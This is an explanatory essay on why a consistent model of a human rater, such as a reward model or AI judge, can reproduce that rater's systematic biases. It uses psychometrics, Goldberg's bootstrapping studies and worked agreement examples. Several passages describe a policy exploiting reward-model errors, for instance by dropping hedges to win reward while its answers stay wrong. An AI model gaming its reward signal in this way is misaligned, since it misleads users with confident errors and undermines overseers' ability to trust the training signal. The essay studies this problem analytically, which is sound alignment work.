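# Reliability versus validity: the danger of a perfectly consistent model of a flawed overseer

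## Reliability, validity and the overseer of an AI system

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it tracks what its users want to measure. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, worked out this distinction for examinations and questionnaires. It matters for AI because developers train AI systems on judgments of their outputs, and many of those judgments now come from a model that imitates the person or group who would otherwise give them. Such a model can be far more consistent than the original judge and still repeat that judge's mistakes.

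Suppose a company pays a rater to compare pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better one in each pair. She works carefully, but she finds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1651" a weaker answer than "It was 1651", whether or not 1651 is right. When the date is wrong, the hedged answer is better because it at least warns the reader, yet she picks the plain one about eight times in ten. The other two times, she happens to be more alert or has just looked up a similar date. The company fits a model to several thousand of her choices and uses the model's scores to train the chatbot. The model learns to penalise hedges, without being instructed to, because doing so predicts her choices.

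Real raters appear to be influenced by how confident a text sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reported that human annotators preferred more assertive outputs, and that assertiveness distorted their marking of errors. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the texts that annotators had chosen and rejected in preference datasets. It found no preference for emphatic language (annotators chose plain text about 9% more often than emphatic text), but annotators did avoid expressions of doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the average correctness rating of correct turns fell from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100 when they contained a hedge.

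Models that stand in for raters show the same bias towards confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. A sensible scorer would rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) appended random confidence scores to responses and found that such models favoured the responses with high scores. This similarity does not prove that the models learned the bias from raters, since they could also have picked it up in earlier training on ordinary text. But a model trained to fit the choices of raters with this bias would be expected to learn it.

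### Why developers replace the overseer with a model

The rater in this example is the *overseer*, the person, group or AI system whose judgments decide which outputs earn reward during training. Her choices are a *judgment signal*, which can also consist of scores or approvals and can come from an overseer or from a model of one. The model that the company fitted to her choices is an *overseer model*, which predicts an overseer's judgments and takes the overseer's place. Many overseer models are *reward models*, which give each output a number and usually learn from pairwise preferences. A *judge* is a person or a language model that delivers verdicts such as "pass" or "A is better". An AI judge fine-tuned on an overseer's past verdicts is also an overseer model, but AI judges are often general-purpose language models that work from a written prompt without being fitted to a particular overseer's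 choices. The chatbot is the *policy*, the AI system that learns to score well on the judgment signal.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes how these pieces fit together in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then ask people to compare pairs of its outputs and fit a reward model to the comparisons. In the last stage, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward. The overseer takes no part in this stage, so the policy learns about her preferences only from the reward model.

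The main reason for the substitution is that every output in the last stage needs a score, and people are too slow to score them all. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges in five weeks, at list prices between 15 cents and 5 dollars per million input tokens. A person making one comparison a minute would need some 9,000 hours to match that, or about four and a half years of full-time work. Fein and colleagues note that developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning to filter training data, search automatically for bad behaviour, and pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them. A human overseer would be too slow for that last task, because the user is waiting for the answer.

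Consistency is the other attraction of a fitted model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes variation in human labels to fatigue, unclear instructions, expertise, culture, interface design, and a drift in standards over the months of a project. A fitted model does not get tired, and research on human experts has often found that a model of a judge outperforms the judge. But consistency does not correct "confidence bias", the preference for a fluent wrong answer, which the same textbook lists among the common errors in preference data.

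### Systematic error and noise

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too heavy is perfectly reliable, but it will show 72 kg for a 70 kg person every time. A worn-out scale that shows 67, 72, 71 and 70 kg for the same person is right on average, but its individual readings are unreliable.

A scale that adds 2 kg to everyone's weight still ranks people correctly, and a reward that was two points too high for every answer would likewise not change which answer a policy learns to give. But a scale that adds 2 kg only for people over 1.80 m will rank a tall person of 79 kg above a short person of 80 kg at every weighing. The rater's dislike of hedges is similar because it affects only the scores of answers that hedge. *Systematic error*, in the sense that matters for training, depends on a property of the item and recurs whenever that property does. *Noise* is error that varies unpredictably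 when the same overseer judges the same item again.

Both are errors relative to some standard, and the choice of standard is less neutral than it looks. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which the textbook chapter *Validity* quotes, apply validity to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. The rater's choices may be a good measure of which answers please users at first sight and a poor measure of which answers are correct. Calling her signal valid or invalid therefore requires a *criterion*, an independent standard of correctness. A history book supplies one for dates. For tone or length there may be none, because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, one user wants the detail that another finds tedious, and "true quality" then means whatever the developer has stipulated.

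With a criterion in hand, the score $s$ that an overseer gives to an output $x$ breaks into three parts:

$$s(x) = q(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q(x)$ is the output's true quality, $b(x)$ is the systematic error for outputs with the properties of $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of a single judgment is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-q)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(b+\varepsilon)^2\big] = b^2 + 2b\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = b^2 + \sigma^2$$

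The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, which leaves the square of the systematic error plus the variance of the noise.

Suppose a rater scores answers on a numerical scale and takes off two points for a hedge that deserves no penalty, and her scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of three points. Her expected squared error on a hedged answer is $4 + 9 = 13$. If she scored the answer on nine separate occasions and the company averaged the results, the noise variance would shrink to $9/9 = 1$ and the error to 5. A model that had learned exactly how she responds on average to each kind of answer would have no noise and an error of 4, so it would be much more accurate than the rater herself. On answers without a hedge, her systematic error may be close to zero, and the model's error would then be close to zero too. But collecting more judgments from the same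 rater would not remove the error of 4 on hedged answers, and a real model would add some error of its own from imperfect fitting.

### Measures of agreement

Nobody observes $q$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ separately. People usually report how often two sets of verdicts match, and what that figure means depends on whose verdicts they are.

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when both graders give one verdict most of the time. Suppose an overseer and an AI judge grade the same 100 answers. Both approve 70, both reject 10, the overseer alone approves 10, and the judge alone approves the other 10. Raw agreement is 80%. But each approves 80% of the answers, and two graders who approved at random at that rate would agree, on average, on a share of $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ of the items.

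*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement one would expect by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the example, $\kappa = (0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$, so agreement between the overseer and the judge is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. If each had approved only half of the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given $\kappa = (0.80 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.6$. It is therefore normal for kappa to be lower than raw agreement, and Norman and colleagues found this gap for every AI judge they tested.

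Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 between the rater and her model would mean that the model copies her perfectly, including her dislike of hedges. Kappa bears directly on validity only when one of the two sets of verdicts is the criterion.

*Test-retest agreement* compares a judge's verdicts with its own verdicts on the same items at a later time or in a fresh run. Norman and colleagues call it a necessary but insufficient quality in a judge, and give the extreme case of a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first and so agrees with itself perfectly. What the agreement measures also depends on what varies between the test and the retest. If a developer runs an AI judge ten times on the same prompt, agreement across those runs measures only the randomness with which the model samples its words, according to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About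 LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026). If the wording of the instruction biases the verdicts, it biases all ten in the same way, so the developer has to vary the wording to detect the bias.

### The limit that reliability sets on validity

Classical test theory, the oldest formal theory of reliability, writes an observed score as a "true score" $T$ plus error. On the usual reading, $T$ is the average that the same measurement would give over endlessly many repetitions. Averaging removes noise and leaves everything else in place, so in the notation used here

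$$T = q + b$$

In classical test theory, the "true" score contains the systematic error. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, call the word "true" poorly chosen for much this reason. It suggests that the score matches the attribute one hoped to measure, but the theory's assumptions concern only how errors behave. The paper recommends treating classical test theory as a theory of noise.

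Reliability, in this theory, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

From here the bound takes two steps. Let $c$ be the criterion, and suppose that noise has no correlation with it. The covariance of $s$ with $c$ is then the same as the covariance of $T$ with $c$, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

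$$\mathrm{corr}(s,c) = \sqrt{\rho}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{corr}(T,c) \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho}$$

since no correlation exceeds 1. *Validity and Reliability*, a teaching text, states the result as a rule: maximum validity equals the square root of reliability. A judgment signal with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate with correctness at 0.8 at most, and one with a reliability of 0.25 at 0.5 at most.

The rule sets an upper limit on validity but no lower limit. Noise multiplies the correlation by $\sqrt{\rho}$, so an erratic overseer cannot be a very valid one. When $\rho$ is 1, the correlation equals $\mathrm{corr}(T,c)$, which can take any value, including zero or a negative number.

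A model of an overseer can be perfectly reliable and still less valid than a noisy human rater, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, over a batch of answers, true quality has a variance of 4, a rater's systematic error a variance of 1, and her noise a variance of 5, with no correlation among the three. Her reliability is $(4+1)/10 = 0.5$, and her scores correlate with quality at 0.63. An ideal model of her would remove the noise, raising reliability to 1 and the correlation to 0.89. If a second rater's systematic error has a variance of 12, an ideal model of her also has a reliability of 1, but its scores correlate with quality at only 0.5. That is lower than the first rater's 0.63, and no measure of consistency would reveal the difference.

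The bound rests on assumptions that training data can violate. The noise must be uncorrelated with the true score and, in the step above, with the criterion. Sijtsma and colleagues assume less. In their version of the theory, errors are uncorrelated with true scores and with one another, but variables outside the test, such as a criterion, might still predict them. *Rejoinder*, a contribution to the debate over reliability coefficients, describes the assumption of uncorrelated errors as an untestable part of the theory. If the rater judges an answer twice in one tired afternoon, or remembers her first verdict, the two errors are positively correlated, so test-retest agreement and any ceiling computed from it come out too high.

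Reliability also depends on the items being judged. It is a ratio of variances, so the same judge looks more reliable on answers that differ widely in quality than on answers that are about equally good. Zhu simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and moved a standard reliability coefficient from about 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the spread of the answers. On a real set of 180 science answers, the coefficient was 0.522 for an AI judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free reference verdicts. Because reinforcement learning keeps changing the outputs, a ceiling calculated on one batch may not hold for the next.

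### The claim against consistent overseer models

The case for suspicion rests on three claims about the systematic errors that modelling leaves behind. The first is that modelling makes these errors more uniform. The rater preferred the plain wrong answer eight times in ten, whereas a reward model that has learned this preference scores that answer higher every time. (Modelling can also turn a habit of being right eight times in ten into one of always being right, so the net effect on accuracy could go either way.) The second claim is that uniform errors are harder to notice, because people who check a judgment signal tend to look for disagreement, and a consistent error produces none. The third is that a policy can *exploit* such errors more easily, which means gaining reward by triggering an error in the signal instead of doing the task better. A chatbot that drops its hedges to please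 the rater fails two times in ten, but the same trick always works on the reward model.

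## Judgmental bootstrapping: why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Decades before anyone trained a chatbot, psychologists began replacing judges with models of those judges, and the models usually predicted better than the people they imitated. This practice is called *judgmental bootstrapping*. The psychologist Robyn Dawes coined the term, according to *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), and it suggests forecasters lifting themselves by their own bootstraps. It is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, a resampling method. This research provides the best argument for replacing an overseer with a model, and an equation that separates the errors modelling removes from those it keeps.

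### Building a model without outcomes

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, described the kind of situation that calls for the method. A psychologist at a suicide prevention centre interviews callers by telephone and estimates how likely each one is to attempt suicide. He seldom learns what became of them, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes. His estimates have some validity, but boredom, fatigue and distraction make them noisy. Goldberg asked whether anything short of collecting outcomes could improve them. His answer was a model of the psychologist himself, which takes four steps to build:

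1. Write down the information the judge uses as numbers, or *cues*: the caller's sex and education, the number and severity of past attempts, whether a weapon is within reach.
2. Have the judge rate a set of cases described by those cues.
3. Regress the ratings on the cues. This gives each cue a weight, and the weighted sum $\hat Y_s = a + b_1X_1 + \dots + b_kX_k$ comes as close as possible to the judge's own ratings.
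4. Use the equation to rate new cases in the judge's place.

The regression predicts what the psychologist would say about a caller, and whether the caller later attempted suicide enters at no point.

Armstrong recommends using more than 100 cases when they come from real life. He also advises analysts to include cues that judges may not know they use. An interviewer may think she considers only job skills when a candidate's looks or accent also sway her. If the analyst includes looks and accent, the equation will capture their influence and apply it to every later candidate.

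The equation gains accuracy by leaving out the judge's noise. But it also leaves out any skill of his that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that one warning sign matters only in combination with another. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg compared the two effects with the *lens model*, in which a judge sees the outcome only through a set of cues, and both the outcome and the judge's verdict depend on those cues. The analysis uses two regressions on the same cues. One predicts the outcome, which serves as the criterion, and the other predicts the judge's verdicts. They yield four quantities:

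- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome: the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- $R_s$ is the predictability of the judge: the correlation between the verdicts and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues in the way that the outcome requires.
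- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the verdicts that the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses.

The judge's validity $r_a$, meaning the correlation between verdicts and outcomes, is then

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

To see why, we can scale the verdicts and the outcomes so that each has a variance of 1. The verdicts split into a weighted sum of the cues, with standard deviation $R_s$, and a residual, with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. The outcomes split in the same way, with $R_e$ in place of $R_s$. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with any weighted sum of them. So the covariance between verdicts and outcomes is the covariance between the two weighted sums plus the covariance between the two residuals, which are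 the two terms of the equation.

When the fitted equation takes the judge's place, its verdicts are a weighted sum of the cues by construction. $R_s$ becomes 1, the residual term vanishes, and the model's validity is

$$r_m = G\,R_e$$

Subtracting the judge's validity gives the model's advantage:

$$\Delta = r_m - r_a = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The expression before the minus sign is the gain from consistency, which grows as the judge becomes more erratic. The expression after it is the loss from discarding what the judge knew beyond the weighted sum. If a weighted sum predicts the outcome perfectly, $R_e$ is 1 and this loss is zero, so the model beats any inconsistent judge of positive validity. As $R_s$ approaches 1, the judge's predictions approach the model's and the advantage shrinks to zero.

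A perfectly reliable judge can still have an $R_s$ below 1. If she always applied the same complicated rule, a weighted sum would not reproduce her verdicts exactly. A linear model drops some of a judge's consistent habits, good or bad, along with her noise. A more flexible model would keep more of those habits.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested the method on a task for which he did have outcomes. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. About half had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that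 the diagnosis depended on the pattern across the scores, which a weighted sum would miss. If they were right, the task should have favoured the judges.

For each clinician, Goldberg regressed the ratings on the 11 scores, then compared the ratings and the model's predictions with the actual diagnoses. The clinicians had an average validity of 0.28 and their models 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled, and no clinician's validity exceeded the model's by more than about 0.01.

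The average values of the four quantities explain this result. $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The models' consistency therefore raised accuracy by $0.68 \times 0.46 \times 0.23 \approx 0.07$, while the lost knowledge lowered it by $0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64 \approx 0.05$. The clinicians saw something in the profiles that the models missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than this knowledge increased it.

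A regression can look more accurate than it is on the cases used to fit it, so Goldberg also fitted the models to only some of the profiles and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. With half of the profiles used for fitting, 86% of the models still beat their clinicians. The figure was 79% with 123 profiles and 72% with 86. But in one of the seven samples, with 181 patients, the clinicians did better, averaging 0.20 to their models' 0.13.

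Averaging the clinicians worked better than modelling them. The mean rating of all 29 had a validity of 0.35, and a model of that mean had 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise ($R_s$ rose to 0.89), so the model could gain little, and it stood to lose more because $C$ had risen to 0.13. Goldberg thought that pooling might generally be the more powerful technique, but it requires every judge to read every case. Armstrong describes a hospital whose twelve physicians spent about 64 working days choosing interns from 200 applicants. A clerk could have entered the data for a model in less than a day.

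### What consistency does for a flawed judge

If $C$ is zero, the lens model equation reduces to $r_a = r_m R_s$, and so

$$r_m = \frac{r_a}{R_s}$$

This reverses the rule by which noise weakens a correlation. Dividing by an $R_s$ below 1 moves the validity further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. With the clinicians' average $R_s$ of 0.77, a judge with a validity of 0.20 has a model with a validity of 0.26, and a judge with a validity of −0.20, who tends to rate the neurotic patients as more psychotic, has a model with a validity of −0.26. Over the full set of profiles, all 29 of Goldberg's clinicians had positive validity, from 0.14 to 0.39, so his comparison includes no judge with negative validity.

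More commonly, a judge is right about most cases and wrong about one type. Suppose that the rater who dislikes hedges picks the better answer in 80% of ordinary pairs, and that her mistakes there are random. In pairs of wrong answers where one is hedged and the other isn't, she picks the better answer 20% of the time. If one pair in ten is of this hedged type, she is right in 74% of all pairs. A model that always makes her more frequent choice is right in every ordinary pair and in none of the hedged ones, so it is right in 90% of all pairs. The company would be right to prefer the model, even though it misses the few hedged pairs that she got right.

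Goldberg's figures show roughly how much a judge's systematic error can matter even when modelling helps. The best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores had a validity of 0.46. Replacing the typical clinician with a perfectly consistent model of that clinician raised validity from 0.28 to 0.31. The remaining gap of 0.15 is $R_e(1-G)$, the validity lost by weighting the scores badly. Modelling recovered none of it because the models reproduced the clinicians' weights.

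Cronbach and Gleser, two experts on psychological testing, had foreseen this in a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes. They discussed a proposal to have a computer learn how an institution assigns personnel and then make the assignments itself. They expected its decisions to be somewhat more valid than the human ones because it would remove the fluctuations in a judge's standards and, if several judges supplied the data, their individual quirks. But they warned that if the judges shared misconceptions, "the simulation method will also use a less-than-optimal strategy".

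The 29 clinicians seem to have shared misconceptions. If each had misweighted the scores in his or her own way, the mistakes would have largely cancelled in the average, and $G$ would have risen close to 1, but it rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. Goldberg also found no relationship between a clinician's consistency, $R_s$, and his or her accuracy.

Armstrong recounts an older case from 1917, in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts' ratings agreed substantially with one another. A model of a typical expert correlated closely with those ratings but only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so we can't tell whether the model improved on them. The model did help expose the experts' mistake, because the weights in a regression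 equation are visible. Similarly, a study of 15 psychiatrists found that they treated suspiciousness as a sign of coming violence. Suspiciousness had a correlation of 0.49 with their predictions and −0.03 with actual assaults.

Armstrong goes further and warns that a model of experts who rely on invalid cues may predict worse than the experts, because it applies the wrong rules more consistently. He mentions peer review, where experiments have found reviewers biased against surprising new findings. A perfectly consistent reviewer with this bias would reject every paper with such a finding, including those that an inconsistent reviewer would have let through.

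Armstrong's other illustration is weaker. In a study of 26,197 Israeli conscripts, the overall ratings of 116 interviewers had a validity of 0.230 for predicting disciplinary trouble, and models of the interviewers had 0.216. Armstrong points to the interviewers' preference for independent recruits, which had no obvious bearing on discipline. But such a preference lowers the interviewers' validity too. Under the lens model equation, a model with positive validity can predict worse than its judge only because of the residual term. More likely, the interviewers noticed something useful that the six cues in the model did not capture.

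### How general the gain is

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined a mathematical analysis with data from many earlier studies. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions", and that people without outcome data could therefore apply it blindly. Later reviews largely support his conclusion, including that the improvement is slight. Armstrong found eleven direct comparisons between models and judges. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

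In one of the eight studies, the result depended heavily on how the cues were coded. 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies from financial ratios, and only 23% of the models were more accurate than the officer they modeled. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after he rescaled them, 72% of the models did better than their officer.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges had an average validity of 0.55 and their models 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training, and 0.01 for experts. Average $C$ was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which means that experts more often knew something the equation left out. The advantage was also larger in laboratories (0.10)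 than in the field (0.06). Karelaia and Hogarth suspect this is because many experimenters built tasks with nothing to notice beyond a weighted sum. They calculated each model's validity as $G\,R_e$ without testing the models on new cases, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resemble real decisions and excludes studies in which judges received feedback. Across 52 tasks and 1,110 models, the models' average gain over the judges was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The paper reports a gain on 42 of the tasks, but its listed values, rounded to two decimals, show 35 gains, six zeros and eleven losses. Two gains of about 0.7 come from a single study with eight student judges, and no other gain exceeds 0.3. The gain was zero on four weather-forecasting tasks, and models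 of clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 to 0.17.

Novices again gained more (0.12) than experts (0.03). But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected the results of a subset of 44 tasks for measurement error and similar distortions, the average gain rose to 0.23 and experts gained slightly more than novices. It is therefore unclear how expertise affects the gain. If the uncorrected figures are more accurate, a developer would gain more from modelling hurried raters with little training than from modelling specialists.

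### How much of the gain comes from the judge

Goldberg explained the model's advantage by saying that it extracts the judge's partly valid strategy and removes the noise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out that comparing a judge with a model of that judge cannot establish this, because any equation is perfectly consistent, even one whose weights don't come from the judge. Testing whether the judge's strategy contributes anything requires comparing the judge's weights with weights from another source.

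Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, did this for five studies, including Goldberg's. For each study they generated 10,000 equations, drawing the size of each weight at random but fixing its sign, so that a cue such as a test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried converting the cues to a common scale and giving them all the same weight. The table lists each method's average correlation with the outcome. The last column is for weights that Dawes and Corrigan fitted to actual outcomes and then tested on other cases.

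| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
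| Value of ellipses under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The models of the judges beat the judges in every study. But random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better in four of the five studies, and equal weights did better in all five. The judges' weighting of the cues seems to have added little and may have done some harm. They contributed by knowing which cues to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

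The reason is that a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate at 0.80, although each doubles a different cue. Suppose the right answer is $X + Y$. A judge who counts $Y$ twice has a validity of 0.95, but one who gets the sign of $Y$ wrong and uses $X - Y$ has a validity of zero.

A bootstrapped model can therefore still predict well when its weights are the wrong size, but not when they have the wrong sign. Dawes limited his claim to cues that point in the same direction whatever the values of the other cues. Higher test scores, for example, are a good sign whether an applicant's grades are poor or excellent. Hedging does not meet this condition, because it makes a wrong answer better and a right answer worse. No single weight on hedging can be correct, so the robustness that Dawes demonstrated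 does not extend to it.

He said that people are good at selecting and coding information and bad at combining it. In a study by Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy, and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived. A regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival, but it was fitted to the survival times. When the model was fitted to the doctors' overall ratings instead, the gain was −0.01, according to Kaufmann and Wittmann, so it took outcome data to learn how to combine the features.

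### A fixed supply of cases

All of these studies measured validity on cases that arose independently of the model. Goldberg's patients had filled in their questionnaires before he fitted any equation to the clinicians' ratings, and his tests on new cases drew on the same pool of 861 profiles. The experimenters who showed people ellipses chose the shapes and colours in advance. Armstrong discusses unusual cases, such as a racehorse with a broken leg when the model has no variable for injuries, and reports that no researcher had found them to be a serious problem. But unusual cases of this kind do not arise from attempts to get a higher score from the model.

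The average gain from using a model of a judge depends on the mix of cases. The model of the rater who dislikes hedges beats her by 90% to 74% when one pair in ten is of the hedged type. When half the pairs are of that type, both are right 50% of the time, and above half she is the better judge. A policy that trains against a reward model changes the mix as it learns. The bootstrapping literature has no data on how accurate a model of a judge remains under those conditions, because nobody in these studies was optimizing the cases to score well on the fitted equation.

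## How agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls

The rater becomes more accurate than her model once the share of hedged pairs is high enough. That threshold depends on how often she errs at random on ordinary items and how often she happens to be right on misleading ones. A worked example with invented figures shows how to find the threshold and why we can't tell from agreement statistics which side of it a model is on.

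### A model that returns the usual verdict

Suppose an overseer makes two-way choices, such as which of two answers is better. She is right 90% of the time on 80% of the items. The other 20% share a misleading feature, such as a confident tone in the worse answer, and she is right on only 40% of those. Within each kind of item, both verdicts are equally common, so two unrelated judges would agree half the time by chance. When she sees an item again, she judges it independently of her first verdict, with the same chance of being right.

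Her accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. Her two verdicts on an item match if she is right both times or wrong both times, which happens on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of ordinary items and $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ of misleading ones. She therefore agrees with herself on $0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.52 = 0.76$ of all items, or a kappa of 0.52 after correcting for chance.

Suppose a company replaces her with a model that always returns, for each item, the verdict she gives more often. The model is right on every ordinary item and wrong on every misleading one, so its accuracy is also 0.80. Its agreement with itself is 1.00, and its agreement with her is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$, for a kappa of 0.68.

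The model and the overseer each get 20 of 100 items wrong, although the model looks better by these measures because it never contradicts itself and matches her verdicts more often than she matches them herself. She makes 8 of her errors on ordinary items and 12 on misleading ones, where her error rate is 60%. The model makes all 20 of its errors on misleading items, where its error rate is 100%.

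A model that was always right would agree with her less, because it would match her verdict only when she was right, which is 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.60. A developer who chose between the two models by their agreement with the overseer would pick the one that gets every misleading item wrong. Training a model to match her verdicts as often as possible will favour the same model over the correct one, because no model that gives one fixed verdict per item can agree with her more often.

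### The break-even share

Let $m$ be the share of misleading items, $u$ the overseer's accuracy on ordinary items and $w$ her accuracy on misleading ones, with $u$ above one half and $w$ below it. Her overall accuracy is $(1-m)u + mw$, and the model's is $1-m$. The model's advantage is

$$(1-m) - \big[(1-m)u + mw\big] = (1-m)(1-u) - mw$$

The model gains $(1-m)(1-u)$ by removing her occasional errors on ordinary items, and loses $mw$ by removing her occasional successes on misleading ones. The two are equal when

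$$m^* = \frac{1-u}{1-u+w}$$

Here $m^* = 0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.20$, so the gain and the loss cancel at a share of 20%. For the rater who dislikes hedges and was right on 80% of ordinary pairs and 20% of hedged ones, $m^* = 0.2/(0.2+0.2) = 0.50$.

In the table, the share of misleading items varies while the overseer's error rates stay fixed. The model's agreement with itself is 1.00 in every row.

| Share of misleading items | Overseer's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Overseer's agreement with herself (kappa) | Model's agreement with overseer (kappa) |
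|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.87 (0.74) |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 (0.52) | 0.84 (0.68) |
| 25% | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.745 (0.49) | 0.825 (0.65) |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 (0.40) | 0.78 (0.56) |

In each row, the model agrees with the overseer 8 percentage points more often than she agrees with herself. This gap is constant only because of the error rates chosen here. Across the rows, the model goes from 5 points more accurate than the overseer to 10 points less accurate. Someone who saw only the agreement figures would see the same improvement at every share.

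The formula counts all errors equally. If an error on a misleading item does three times as much damage as an error elsewhere, the loss from modelling is three times as large, and the break-even share falls to $0.1/(0.1 + 3 \times 0.4)$, or about 8%.

The result may seem to conflict with the earlier formula for numerical scores, $b^2 + \sigma^2$, in which removing noise always reduces the expected error. The difference is that a two-way verdict can only be right or wrong. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, derived the corresponding formula for such verdicts. His subject was learning algorithms retrained on different samples of data, but the algebra also applies to an overseer who judges the same item on different occasions. Her error rate is the share of items on which her usual verdict is wrong, plus her departures from a usual verdict that is right,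 minus her departures from one that is wrong:

$$\text{error} = m + (1-m)(1-u) - mw = 0.20 + 0.08 - 0.08 = 0.20$$

Domingos writes that if a learner is biased on an example, "increasing variance decreases loss". He thought this helped explain why some very unstable learning algorithms predict well.

### Majority votes

Asking several overseers and taking the majority verdict also removes noise. Suppose each overseer has the same error rates as in the example and judges independently. The table gives the results for panels of different sizes when 20% of items are misleading. The last column compares one panel's verdicts with those of a second panel of the same size.

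| Overseers on the panel | Right on ordinary items | Right on misleading items | Overall accuracy | Agreement between two panels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.760 (0.52) |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.848 | 0.865 (0.73) |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.857 | 0.900 (0.80) |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.267 | 0.853 | 0.920 (0.84) |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.154 | 0.831 | 0.948 (0.90) |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 (1.00) |

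As panels grow, accuracy peaks at five overseers and then declines towards its starting point, while agreement between panels keeps rising. An infinitely large panel gives the same verdicts as the model of a single overseer.

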